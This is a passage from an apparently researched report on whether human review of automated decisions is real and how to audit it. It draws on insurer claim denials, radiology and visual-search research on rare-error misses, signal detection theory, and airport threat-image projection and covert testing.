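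The ICO did not publish such rates. It reports only that it often saw signs of this neglect, and that employers could not consistently show how they had reduced the risk of managers relying too heavily on the scores. These findings suggest the weakness was common, but they don't show how many applicants it affected. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a company that sells background checks, in which 37 per cent of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff said they automated rejections entirely, and so did not claim that a person reviewed them. The ICO now expects employers either to provide the legal safeguards for automated decisions or to involve a person meaningfully in the decision about every candidate.

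### Claims denied in 1.2 seconds

Review times can sometimes settle whether human review is real when override rates cannot. The American health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to check each test or treatment on a claim against a list of diagnoses for which the company considered it acceptable. If the diagnosis did not match, the system marked the claim for denial and sent it to a company doctor to sign. According to internal records obtained by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

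At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours to review. A few reviews may have been much longer than the average, but if reading a patient's file properly takes five minutes, the doctors could have read at most 1,200 files in that time, or 0.4 per cent of the total, and only by spending no time on the others. For any system, the largest share of cases that could have had a real review is the average review time divided by the shortest time in which someone could do the job.

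Monthly totals support the same conclusion without relying on Cigna's timing. One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even if she had spent eight hours a day on them for 40 working days, she would have had less than ten seconds for each claim.

Former employees' explanation was that the doctors signed denials in batches without opening the files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one said. Cigna called it "incorrect" to say that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. In a statement read during a television interview carried by OPB, an American public broadcaster, it added that automation gives medical directors time for more complex reviews. That may be a good reason not to have doctors check these claims,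 but it isn't evidence that they checked them.

The review times do not show whether the denials were correct. Alan Muney, the doctor whose team built the system, said it identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse. If the list of approved diagnoses was sound, many of the 300,000 denials may have been correct. It is also unclear how many of the claims sent to the doctors were approved, so there is no override rate to compare with the times. The Hospitalist reports that Cigna members have sued over the practice.

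A long review time would not have proved that the company's reviews were genuine. Most software measures how long a case stays open on a screen, and a doctor can leave one open during lunch. Setting a minimum time would encourage doctors to do this. A reviewer can also study a file for ten minutes and still defer to the computer's answer. Whether review times vary with the amount of work is somewhat more informative, because reviewers who spend as long on a two-page file as on a 200-page one are probably not reading the long one.

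### Why successful appeals are a poor measure of errors

Appeals provide a second opinion on whether a decision was right, which override rates and review times do not. In a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, software that estimates how long patients will need care after leaving hospital, the plaintiffs allege that patients won more than 90 per cent of their appeals against denials. The same share of all denials would be wrong only if the people who appealed were typical of everyone who was refused.

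Few people appeal. Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5 per cent of people would challenge a PxDx denial. In the table, two invented insurers each deny 100,000 claims, receive appeals against 5 per cent of the denials and lose 90 per cent of those appeals. The appeal body in this example always decides correctly.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 5,000 | 90,000 |
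| Wrong denials appealed | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Right denials appealed | 500 | 500 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 90% | 90% |
| **Wrong denials never appealed** | **500** | **85,500** |

Suppose two insurers each deny 100,000 claims, and each receives 5,000 appeals, of which 4,500 succeed. At insurer A, nearly everyone with a wrong denial appeals and hardly anyone else does. At insurer B, people appeal more or less at random. The successful appeals show that each insurer wrongly denied at least 4,500 claims, or 4.5 per cent of its denials. Nobody has checked the 95,000 denials without an appeal, so judging by the appeals alone, the true figure at either insurer could be anywhere from 4.5 to 99.5 per cent.

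People who appeal may differ from those who don't in ways that raise or lower the success rate. People whose denials are plainly absurd have more reason to appeal, which makes denials in general look worse than they are. But many people with a good case don't appeal because they are ill, don't know how, or decide that the money isn't worth the trouble. Former Cigna employees said that PxDx mostly covered tests and treatments costing a few hundred dollars, and that the company knew many patients would pay such bills to avoid the hassle. So a low number of appeals is not evidence that the denials were right.

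The success rate also depends on who decides the appeal. Nick van Terheyden, whose claim Dopke had denied, wanted Cigna to pay $350 for a blood test that had found a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he had learned of the deficiency from the test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer ruled that it had been necessary. This denial would count as correct in statistics on Cigna's internal appeals but as wrong in statistics on external reviews. Van Terheyden was also a doctor, unlike most patients who receive such a letter.

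A successful appeal does not always mean that the first reviewer was careless. Patients often send new documents with an appeal, so the denial may have been reasonable on the evidence available at the time. An insurer may also drop its objection because contesting a small bill costs more than paying it.

Appeals also usually reveal mistakes in only one direction. A patient may challenge a refusal, but nobody appeals against a payment they should not have received. A woman whom VioGén wrongly places at low risk may not find out until she is attacked. AlgorithmWatch reports that a prisoner in Catalonia would find it very hard to challenge a RisCanvi score, because judges regard the prison administration as having made the decision. When courts firmly believe that a person made the decision, fewer appeals will test whether that person checked the software's answer.

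## Why attentive reviewers miss rare errors

Research on radiologists suggests that a reviewer who approved a wrongful denial or a mistaken risk score may still have looked at it carefully. Radiologists miss tumours that they have looked straight at, and they appear to miss a larger share when tumours are rare. An auditor who does not allow for this may blame a careful reviewer for an ordinary miss, or pass a reviewer who did well only because the test contained many errors.

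### Looking without seeing

Eye-tracking researchers divide the tumours that radiologists miss into three groups, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016). In the first, the radiologist's eyes never land on the tumour. In the second, they rest on it for less than about half a second. In the third, the radiologist studies it at length and decides that it is nothing. Researchers have traditionally considered the three groups about equal in size, which would mean that the radiologist's eyes reached the tumour in roughly two-thirds of misses.

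Wolfe and two colleagues put a picture of a gorilla into a stack of chest scans, and only 4 of 24 radiologists reported it. They were looking for small, round, white nodules, and the gorilla was large and black. *Normal blindness* (Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe, 2022) argues that such failures, like overlooked typing errors and unseen cyclists, come from mental processes that usually serve people well.

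Chance also plays a large part. Wolfe and Choi (2025) note in *Error-prone states in visual search* that people asked to find a letter T among Ls miss 5 to 10 per cent of the targets. Missing a T once usually did not change a person's chance of missing it when they saw the same display again. One missed planted error is therefore weak evidence about the reviewer who missed it. Even so, patients can sue radiologists over a cancer that was visible in hindsight.

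### Ability and willingness to object

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates how well people can tell two things apart from how willing they are to report one of them. Applied to review, the theory assumes every output arouses some degree of suspicion. Wrong outputs arouse more on average, but some correct outputs arouse more than some wrong ones. The reviewer overrides an output when suspicion passes a threshold.

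In the usual version of the model, suspicion follows one bell curve for right outputs and another of the same width for wrong ones. Two numbers then describe the reviewer, where h is the detection rate and f the false override rate:

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −½[z(h) + z(f)]

The function z turns a rate into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A rate of 50 per cent gives 0, 84 per cent gives about 1, and 16 per cent gives about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. A reviewer who cannot tell right from wrong at all has a d′ of zero. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves, and a positive value means reluctance to object. (Doctors use "sensitivity" for the detection rate itself, which causes endless confusion.)

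Suppose a clerk catches 84 per cent of wrong outputs and overrides 16 per cent of right ones. The z values are 1 and −1, so d′ is 2 and c is 0. A year later the clerk catches 50 per cent of wrong outputs and overrides 2.3 per cent of right ones. The z values are now 0 and −2, so d′ is still 2 but c has risen to 1.

The clerk can tell correct outputs from incorrect ones as well as before, but now needs stronger evidence before objecting. The higher threshold may even be sensible. In 1,000 outputs with 10 errors, the clerk caught about eight errors and made 157 needless overrides at the old threshold, but catches five and makes 23 needless overrides at the new one. An auditor who measured only the detection rate would see it fall from 84 to 50 per cent and might wrongly send the clerk for retraining.

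### When the target becomes rare

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to find a tool in pictures of overlapping, semi-transparent objects, like X-rays of luggage. A tool appeared in either 50 per cent or 1 per cent of the pictures (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017). Volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when they were common and 30 per cent when they were rare, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). They could look at each picture for as long as they liked. They also raised fewer false alarms when tools were rare, so they had become less willing to report one.

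People miss a larger share of targets when fewer cases contain one. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have found it in searches for road hazards, skin lesions and cancers on mammograms.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, participants became more inclined to answer "nothing there". Their decision criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect in psychology, while their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change reliably. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. The true effect may be somewhat smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts and fewer than half of the eligible results had enough data to include. Most of the rare-target conditions had targets in 2 to 5 per cent of cases, so the evidence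 is thinner for errors that occur once in a thousand.

The effect may depend on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after every picture whether they had been right. Constant feedback teaches people how rare the targets are. Most reviewers of automated decisions get no such feedback, and some experiments without it found no shift. In a few tasks that involved sorting borderline items, people without feedback shifted the other way, stretching a category to cover milder examples as it grew rarer. A reviewer of benefit claims might likewise begin to query trivial oddities once serious errors became scarce. We therefore can't assume that laboratory figures apply to office review.

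Some laboratory misses also happen because people who have pressed "absent" a hundred times press it again before they have finished looking. They can catch some of these mistakes if the experimenter lets them correct their last answer. The same could well happen to somebody who clicks "approve" all day, though it is a less likely explanation for errors missed by a specialist writing a medical report.

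### Attempts to cure it

In a follow-up published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one raised the detection of rare targets. That remedy was short bursts of searching in which targets were common and people learned after each picture whether they had been right. False alarms rose as well, which suggests that the bursts mainly made people more willing to report a target.

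In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 102 students looking for a T among Ls. Each student did 250 ordinary trials with and without 50 extra trials that gave feedback. A tenth of the ordinary trials contained a T. Some students got the extra trials as one block in the middle, and others got them scattered throughout. Both arrangements improved detection in the ordinary trials by a similar amount.

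The benefit was mainly for the kind of target students met most often. In a later experiment, they looked for either a T or an O, and one of the two made up 80 per cent of the extra targets. Detection of that letter rose from 70.5 to 78.9 per cent, while detection of the other rose from 66.9 to 69.9 per cent, a difference that could have been chance. Eye tracking in another experiment showed that students looked more at shapes resembling the more common letter. False alarms stayed below 2 per cent, so here the extra targets seem to have guided the search and not just made students readier to report a target.

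Planted errors are harder to use as a measurement because planting them can improve the performance being tested, mostly on errors of the planted kind. An employer may welcome that improvement, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

Other remedies have failed or brought new problems. Showing people which parts of the picture they had not looked at made no difference. Asking them to pick the item that most resembled the target removed the effect completely, but then they picked something in every picture. When another team also asked whether the chosen item really was a target, the effect returned. Falsely telling people that they have missed targets does make them more willing to object, but an employer who tried it would be deceiving its staff about their work.

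### Fifty cancers in a working clinic

Most of these volunteers had nothing at stake. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested specialists doing their real job. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service under invented names. The fourteen radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case while reading it. Anyone who tried to file an abnormal report on one then learned that it had been inserted. The added cases raised the share with cancer from about 0.3 per cent to about 1 per cent.

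Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session of about three hours. They knew it was a study, and half of the cases contained cancer.

| | Working clinic | Test session |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with cancer | about 1% | 50% |
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists in the clinic missed 15 of the 50 cancers. In the test session, all six readers found the same seven of those 15, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. So the missed cancers were visible to specialists from the same department using the same equipment.

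An auditor who relied on the test session would have concluded that the department caught 88 per cent of these cancers, but in daily practice it caught 70 per cent. An examination used to certify reviewers could overstate their performance in the same way.

Rarity may not explain the whole difference, because the clinic and the test session also differed in surroundings, pace and what the radiologists believed was at stake. Evans and colleagues reply that people should try harder for real patients than for an experiment, which would have pushed the result the other way. That is reasonable, but radiologists in a clinic also have interruptions and a queue, and their recalls send real women for more tests.

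The radiologists' sensitivity may have changed along with their willingness. By the formulas above, the criterion was about 0.2 in the clinic and −0.3 in the test session, which is the expected direction. But sensitivity was also lower in the clinic, at about 1.4 compared with 1.8. With 50 cancers and 50 healthy cases, a gap that size could be chance, and both numbers are rough because they combine the answers of several radiologists. The drop in false alarms was not statistically significant.

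Wolfe suggests that rarity may cause perhaps half of the misses in breast screening. That estimate depends on the comparison between the clinic and the test, so it is best treated as a guess at the scale of the problem. Evans and colleagues proposed planting cases as a routine audit, since this measures detection without taking people away from their work.

### The decline over a watch

Time on duty also affects how many rare events people miss. In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and reported the occasional double step. They missed about one in six during the first half hour and about one in four after that. Later researchers found similar declines in detection in many monitoring tasks and named them the vigilance decrement.

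Researchers have long disputed why people catch fewer errors the longer they review. Some hold that sustained attention uses up a limited mental resource, and others that monotonous work lets the mind wander. Researchers also disagree about whether people become less able to tell errors from correct work or just less willing to report them, which is hard to determine when false alarms are very rare.

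Suppose a reviewer's false override rate falls from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent during a shift, and the detection rate falls from 46 to 24 per cent. Sensitivity stays at 3. But a test with 500 correct outputs will often record no false overrides at either time, and z has no finite value for a rate of zero. A common fix, which Caruso and colleagues also use, replaces zero with one divided by twice the number of correct outputs, here 0.1 per cent. The calculated sensitivity then drops from 3 to about 2.4, although the reviewer's ability hasn't changed.

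It is also unclear how much of this applies to people who review decisions. In the classic experiments the signal often lasted only a fraction of a second, so anyone who glanced away missed it, whereas a benefit claim stays on the screen until the clerk acts. Someone watching a coding agent's actions scroll past is much closer to Mackworth's observers. In most office review, detection could plausibly fall late in the day, but testers would have to measure this by planting errors then as well as in the morning.

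### When the machine gives the wrong answer

People in the search experiments saw only the picture. A reviewer of automated decisions also sees the machine's answer, and researchers have tested how that answer influences reviewers by deliberately making it wrong.

In the 2023 mammography experiment cited by the EDPS, Dratsch and colleagues had radiologists grade each mammogram on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct grade about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20 per cent of the time, the middle group 25 per cent and the most experienced 46 per cent.

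Experience therefore helped a lot, but even the most experienced radiologists lost about 36 percentage points. The gap overstates the harm from bad advice, because good advice probably raised the 80 per cent figure above what the radiologists would have achieved alone.

In the heart-sound study that Neely described, accuracy fell less, by about 23 percentage points, but the physicians had many more wrong answers that could have alerted them to a problem. The two studies also differed too much in tasks and scoring to show whether radiologists do better or worse than other doctors.

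Both experiments used far more wrong advice than a good system would give. If the advice were wrong once in a hundred cases, reviewers would tend to miss a larger share of the errors, both because errors would be rare and because people defer to the machine. These two effects may overlap, since a person who trusts a system because it is usually right also expects few errors. Experience helped Dratsch's radiologists resist bad suggestions, but Caruso and colleagues found no sign that it reduces the prevalence effect.

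### Better systems, weaker reviewers

The formula for the override rate assumed that a reviewer's detection rate stays the same from one system to the next. Because of the prevalence effect, the detection rate can fall when the system improves, even if the reviewer is trying just as hard.

A calculation shows why this need not involve any failing. Take a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who wants to make as few mistakes as possible and counts a missed error and a needless override as equally bad. This reviewer should override an output only when it is more likely wrong than right. If e is the system error rate, the best criterion is then:

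c = ln[(1 − e)/e] / d′

As errors become rarer, c rises, because a reviewer needs stronger evidence before an error becomes the more likely explanation. The table applies the formula to 10,000 outputs.

| System error rate | Best criterion | Detection rate | False override rate | Wrong outputs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 84% | 16% | about 790 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 46% | 1.8% | about 540 |
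| 1% | 2.3 | 10% | 0.05% | about 90 |

The public is still better off with the best system, because far fewer wrong decisions get through. But the reviewer now adds very little, catching about 10 of the 100 errors and reversing about 5 correct decisions. An organisation that cites its reviewer as the safeguard against the remaining errors would be mistaken, even though this reviewer is attentive, capable and perfectly rational.

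These results depend heavily on the assumption that a missed error and a needless override are equally bad. If a missed error did 99 times as much harm, the best criterion at a 1 per cent error rate would return to zero. The reviewer would then catch 84 per cent of errors but make about 1,570 needless overrides in 10,000 outputs. A manager who demands a high detection rate without giving reviewers more time or better information is in effect asking for those overrides. The manager should say so, because reviewers who fear trouble for each needless override will want stronger evidence before overriding.

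A detection rate means little to an auditor who doesn't know how frequent errors were when it was measured. A result from a training session in which a third of the cases were wrong does not describe a reviewer who meets one error a week, and a result from last year's system may not hold after an upgrade. Planting errors also raises their frequency. Airports do this deliberately, using software that projects false threats into X-ray images partly to counteract the rarity of real ones (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*).

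Whether reviewers catch an error depends partly on how often that kind of error appears, as well as on how often errors appear overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Players spotted 27 per cent of these very rare items but 92 per cent of those that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time. A clerk who reliably notices mistyped ages may likewise overlook the one file in a thousand that the software has matched to the wrong person, and a test made up only of mistyped ages would not reveal this weakness.

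## Threat image projection in airport baggage screening

Many airports use threat image projection (TIP) to test baggage screeners during ordinary shifts. The software inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. TIP is a very large seeded-error test, and researchers have compared its results with screeners' success at finding real weapons.

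### How a planted threat works

The software draws on a library of threat images. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) studied a European airport with two types of X-ray machine, each with its own library of about 1,000 images. More than half showed homemade bombs, and the rest showed guns, knives and other prohibited items. Each object appeared in four images taken from different angles, so each library held about 250 objects. British airports use government-approved images, according to the Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library*.

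During a shift, the software chooses bags at random and adds a threat to each image at a random position. Airports usually do this with 1 to 4 per cent of bags. Screeners know about the testing, but the images with planted threats are not marked.

A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether the threat was planted. If it was, the screener examines the image again without it, so spotting a planted threat does not lead to a search of an innocent passenger's bag. Otherwise, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. Screeners also get a message when they miss a planted threat.

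The system stores each result under the screener's personal login. The usual score is the detection rate, the share of planted threats the screener found. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who score below a minimum must take extra training and pass a test before they return to the X-ray screen, as Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* Some airports also reward or penalise screeners based on their scores.

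For suitcases that go into the aircraft's hold, the software can instead show a complete, prepared image of a bag that isn't there, because the screeners often work where they cannot see the luggage. A screener at a cabin baggage checkpoint may see the passenger and the bag, and would then notice the switch. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, point out that prepared images can also show harmless bags, which lets an airport count false alarms.

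### From radar rooms to airport rules

Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea of threat image projection (TIP) to work on radar operators and factory inspectors, which the British psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed in 1964. In 1990, the US Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to improve the human side of aviation security. The FAA responded with a programme that combined computer-based training with TIP.

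*Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000* (Cormier and Fobes, 1996) describes planned trials at airports in San Francisco, Atlanta and Manila. The FAA wanted to know whether TIP kept screeners good at finding bombs and whether it could measure individual screeners' performance. It also planned to study how repeated images affected the results and to give a memory test.

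The plan is especially relevant to human review because operators in those trials reviewed a machine's alarms. The machine, the CTX 5000, scanned checked luggage and raised an alarm if it detected a possible explosive, and an operator then decided whether the threat was real. Bags without an alarm went through without an operator's decision, so the plan counted the machine's detections separately from the operators'. If the machine flags 90 per cent of bombs and operators confirm 80 per cent of those, together they catch 72 per cent, and even perfect operators could not raise the total above 90 per cent.

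The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) sets technical rules for TIP, and the UK keeps its own version of the regulation. Threats must appear in varied positions, and screeners must get no hint of them before the feedback message. The system must store individual results for at least 12 months. National authorities must regularly check that the planted images are realistic and the libraries are up to date. If an airport uses complete prepared images, its library must be large enough that a screener is unlikely to see the same one twice in 12 months.

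As of 2016, the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) required airport security directors to check TIP results every month and retrain any screener who fell below a secret target. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined this policy in *Aviation Security* (2016).

GAO also found that the TSA had switched TIP off for long periods on new X-ray machines because of software problems. In the 2013 fiscal year, nearly 14 per cent of airports sent no TIP results to the national database, and the TSA had no procedure for noticing the gaps. GAO recommended that the TSA make airports submit complete results, and later recorded this as done. A regulator who accepts planted-error results as evidence would need to check how much of the work they cover, because an average leaves out the machines on which nobody ran the test.

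### Do the scores mean anything?

A test is reliable if a screener would get about the same score on another batch of images. It is valid if the score reflects how well the screener finds real weapons. Researchers express reliability as a number from 0 to 1. At 0.7, real differences between screeners account for 70 per cent of the variation in their scores, and chance, such as getting an easy batch of images, accounts for the rest.

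Chance strongly affects TIP scores, because the software may put the same knife in a nearly empty bag for one screener and behind a laptop for another. To find out how many images are needed for this luck to even out, Buser and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 planted threats shown to 728 screeners between July 2015 and June 2019. They randomly divided each screener's results into two groups, keeping the dates balanced, and measured how closely the two groups' scores agreed. They repeated this 10,000 times.

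In the first two and a half years, when screeners on average found fewer than 90 per cent of the planted threats, about 100 images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7. After that, the same reliability required many more images.

| Reliability | Images needed per screener, first half-year | Images needed per screener, last half-year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
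| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

The numbers of images needed to tell screeners apart doubled because screeners were finding nearly all the threats, so their scores bunched together near the top. Random error in the scores fell over the four years. By the end, the test was worse for ranking screeners but no worse for checking whether each one found most of the threats.

It is unclear whether the screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognize the images. The airport said it replaced at least 10 per cent of the images a year, so most stayed in use from one year to the next. Screeners saw an average of 345 planted threats every six months, divided about equally between the two libraries. At that rate, a screener would see a given image about once every three years but would see the same object, from some angle, more than once a year, which could be enough to make some objects familiar.

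A reliability of 0.7 is good enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. If a score has consequences for one person, such as compulsory retraining, testing experts recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. In the last half-year, 82 per cent of the airport's screeners had seen too few images to reach 0.8, and none had seen enough for 0.9.

Monthly scores would be even less reliable, with a reliability of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 at this airport's average of about 58 images a month. American screeners may see more or fewer images, but a rule that requires retraining after one bad month will probably include some people who were merely unlucky. That may be acceptable if the only consequence is some extra training, but dismissing people on the same basis would be much harder to defend.

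To check validity, the researchers used the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people recruited by the airport carried real prohibited items through security unannounced. The 474 screeners tested found the item 79 per cent of the time on average. For each test, the researchers calculated the screener's TIP score over the six months before and after it. They also allowed for the type of item, the checkpoint, the X-ray machine and the complexity of the test.

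Screeners whose TIP scores were one standard deviation higher had nearly 50 per cent higher odds of finding the real item. If an average screener had a 79 per cent chance of finding it, a screener one standard deviation above average would have a chance of about 85 per cent, and one a standard deviation below average would have a chance of about 72 per cent.

This is good evidence that TIP measures something real, but the link is moderate. The complexity of the test mattered much more than the screener's score. In the researchers' model, an average screener's chance of finding a gun at one checkpoint fell from about 82 per cent in the simplest tests to about 35 per cent in the most complex. A detection rate from TIP or covert tests therefore depends heavily on how hard the test items were to detect.

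The scores were also higher in TIP than in the covert tests, so a screener who finds 90 per cent of planted images will probably find a smaller share of real weapons. The comparison comes from one airport, and an earlier American study by Mitroff and colleagues found a modest link in one set of data and none in another. Airports are replacing these machines with scanners that produce 3D images, according to Godwin, Liversedge and colleagues in *Time on Task Effects During Interactive Visual Search*. Screeners can rotate these images and zoom in on them, so the old results may not hold for that task.

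### Threats that look fake

Some planted threats are easy to recognise as plants. Riz à Porta and colleagues first interviewed nine screeners about the flaws they noticed in these images at work. A bomb might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or float at an angle above a neatly packed laptop. Other images were technically convincing but showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying in an open tray, where a terrorist would expect staff to see it. None of the nine had noticed clues outside the image, such as a delay or a noise from the computer.

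The researchers then asked 51 other screeners to rate a sample of 600 planted images from their airport. The screeners judged that 24 per cent of the images contained artefacts (visible flaws in how the software had placed the threat), 26 per cent showed unrealistic scenarios, and 34 per cent had at least one of these problems.

Nearly all the problems occurred in images of trays of loose items. Of the threats the software placed among coats, keys and laptops, 65 per cent had an artefact or an unrealistic scenario, compared with 8 per cent of those it placed inside bags. Many objects overlap in a full bag, and it is often impossible to tell from an X-ray image which is on top, so an inserted threat looks less out of place. Airports could improve the test by planting more threats in bags, but if they never planted any in trays, screeners might stop checking trays carefully.

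Fake-looking threats inflate scores because a screener can notice the flaw in the image without recognising the weapon, and real weapons have no such flaws. An unrealistic scenario also tends to leave the weapon in plain view. A screener who finds 70 per cent of the realistic planted threats and all of the 34 per cent that look wrong would score about 80 per cent. A weaker colleague who also finds all the fake-looking threats but only half of the realistic ones would score 67 per cent, so the inflation also reduces the gap between them from 20 points to 13.

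The effect in real screening is probably smaller. The raters knew that every image contained a planted threat, they could make the software outline it, and the researchers had asked them to look for flaws. Screeners with a queue of passengers would miss some of those flaws. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that TIP is still useful because two-thirds of the images looked realistic. That is a fair reason to use TIP scores to compare screeners, but not to treat a score as the share of real weapons a screener would find.

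Artefacts could also harm security, since screeners who learn that flaws earn praise may start searching for flaws.

### What a fair score requires

Hofer and Schwaninger asked what an airport needs before it can use TIP to judge an individual screener. They compared 333 cabin baggage screeners, whose machines inserted threats into images of real bags, with 74 hold baggage screeners, who saw complete prepared images. For the cabin screeners, scores on odd and even days correlated at only 0.33 after seven months. For the hold screeners, the correlation was 0.70 after one month and 0.94 after 16.

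The hold baggage test had two advantages. It was harder, so scores did not bunch near the top, and each threat always appeared in the same bag at the same position. Experts had combined each of 64 bombs with eight bags of varying difficulty. This removed much of the luck from the test, although the study cannot show how much each advantage contributed.

The researchers recommend pooling results over a long enough period and using a large image library that represents the items screeners are supposed to find. An airport should also consider how difficult each image is, which depends on the object, its angle, what lies on top of it and how cluttered the bag is. Screeners need individual logins so that the airport can tell whose result it is.

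They also want airports to measure false alarms. Some of the cabin screeners never raised an alarm on a bag without a planted threat, while one did so for 19 per cent of bags. These alarms are a poor measure of mistakes, however, because some of the bags did contain a prohibited item. In the later study by Buser and colleagues, many of the rejected bags contained only too much liquid or a laptop that the passenger had not taken out. Planting harmless bags solves this, because the testers know that every alarm on one is false.

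Even when false alarms are recorded, the usual measure of sensitivity, d′, can mislead. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes an experiment in which 71 professional screeners searched images for threats. When threats appeared in an eighth of the images instead of half, the screeners found a smaller share of them and worked faster, yet their d′ went up. They had probably not become better at the job. The usual formula assumes that screeners' suspicion varies as much among dangerous bags as among harmless ones, but in X-ray screening it seems to vary more among the dangerous ones. An alternative formula that allows for this difference avoids the misleading increase.

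### How long a screener can keep looking

Because TIP runs all day, researchers can use it to study working conditions without taking screeners off duty. European rules limit continuous X-ray screening to 20 minutes, after which screeners take a break or change tasks. The limit probably comes from laboratory research on watchkeeping rather than from studies of baggage screening.

In a 2016 study of real shifts, Meuter and Lacherez found that screeners' detection rate stayed steady for 30 minutes when the pace was slow. When screeners examined more than 5.4 images a minute, it fell from 94 per cent to 92 per cent after 20 minutes and to 87 per cent after 30.

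Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, got a similar result from a four-month trial. They let 22 screeners work for up to an hour in a quiet room away from the checkpoint, while 19 others kept to 20 minutes. Among the screeners in the longer sessions, detection fell over time only when the workload was high. These screeners also decided faster and sent fewer bags for a search as a session went on. They could stop whenever they felt tired, and their sessions lasted 35 minutes on average, so the results for a full hour come mainly from people who felt able to continue.

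*Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger study, covering about 642,000 planted threats shown to 1,482 screeners. Detection fell slightly during a session, and fell more under a high workload. Working in a quiet room raised the odds of finding a threat by about 11 per cent. But these effects were small compared with the differences between individual screeners. An organisation that worries about tired reviewers should therefore look at how many cases they must finish per hour and who is reviewing, as well as how long they work.

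### Sending a person with a real weapon

A covert test covers much more of the checkpoint than TIP does. The tester may hide an item under their clothes, so finding it depends on the body scanner and a pat-down. If the item is in a bag, the X-ray screener has to notice something odd and a colleague then has to search the bag properly. The item also goes through the real X-ray machine, so a covert test can reveal that the machine produces poor images. TIP cannot detect that fault because it adds the threat to the image after the scan.

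Covert tests also remind screeners that a threat may be real. Screeners who see threats only through TIP may wrongly conclude that a bag is safe once the software indicates that it planted nothing there.

In the spring of 2015, the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security, who oversees the TSA from outside, ran covert tests of airport checkpoints. The findings led the TSA to retrain its screeners nationwide, and GAO reported that about 98 per cent of them had completed the eight-hour course by the end of that fiscal year. The course covered how bombs work, how people might talk their way past a check and what the equipment could not detect. Some of these topics have nothing to do with reading X-ray images, so screeners could have scored well on TIP and still failed the covert tests.

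The public can learn little about whether the retraining worked. The results of the TSA's covert tests are classified or otherwise restricted, and GAO (2017) left them out of the public version of a later report. The restriction is reasonable, since a list of failed tests would help an attacker, but it means passengers have to take officials' word that screening has improved.

A covert test can give misleading results if screeners know about it. The TSA ran about 6,500 local covert tests a year, for which each airport recruited people to carry prohibited items. In 2015 it hired a contractor to run the same kind of test at 40 airports, and screeners did worse than before. TSA officials suspected that screeners had often known about the local tests. Staff at seven of the ten airports that GAO contacted said it was hard to find testers nobody would recognise, and one airport relied on customs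 officers and local government employees.

Screeners who recognise a tester can pass without doing the work that the test should measure, just as they can when a planted image contains an artefact. This also supports using outside testers, because an airport's own managers know its staff and have a reason to want good results.

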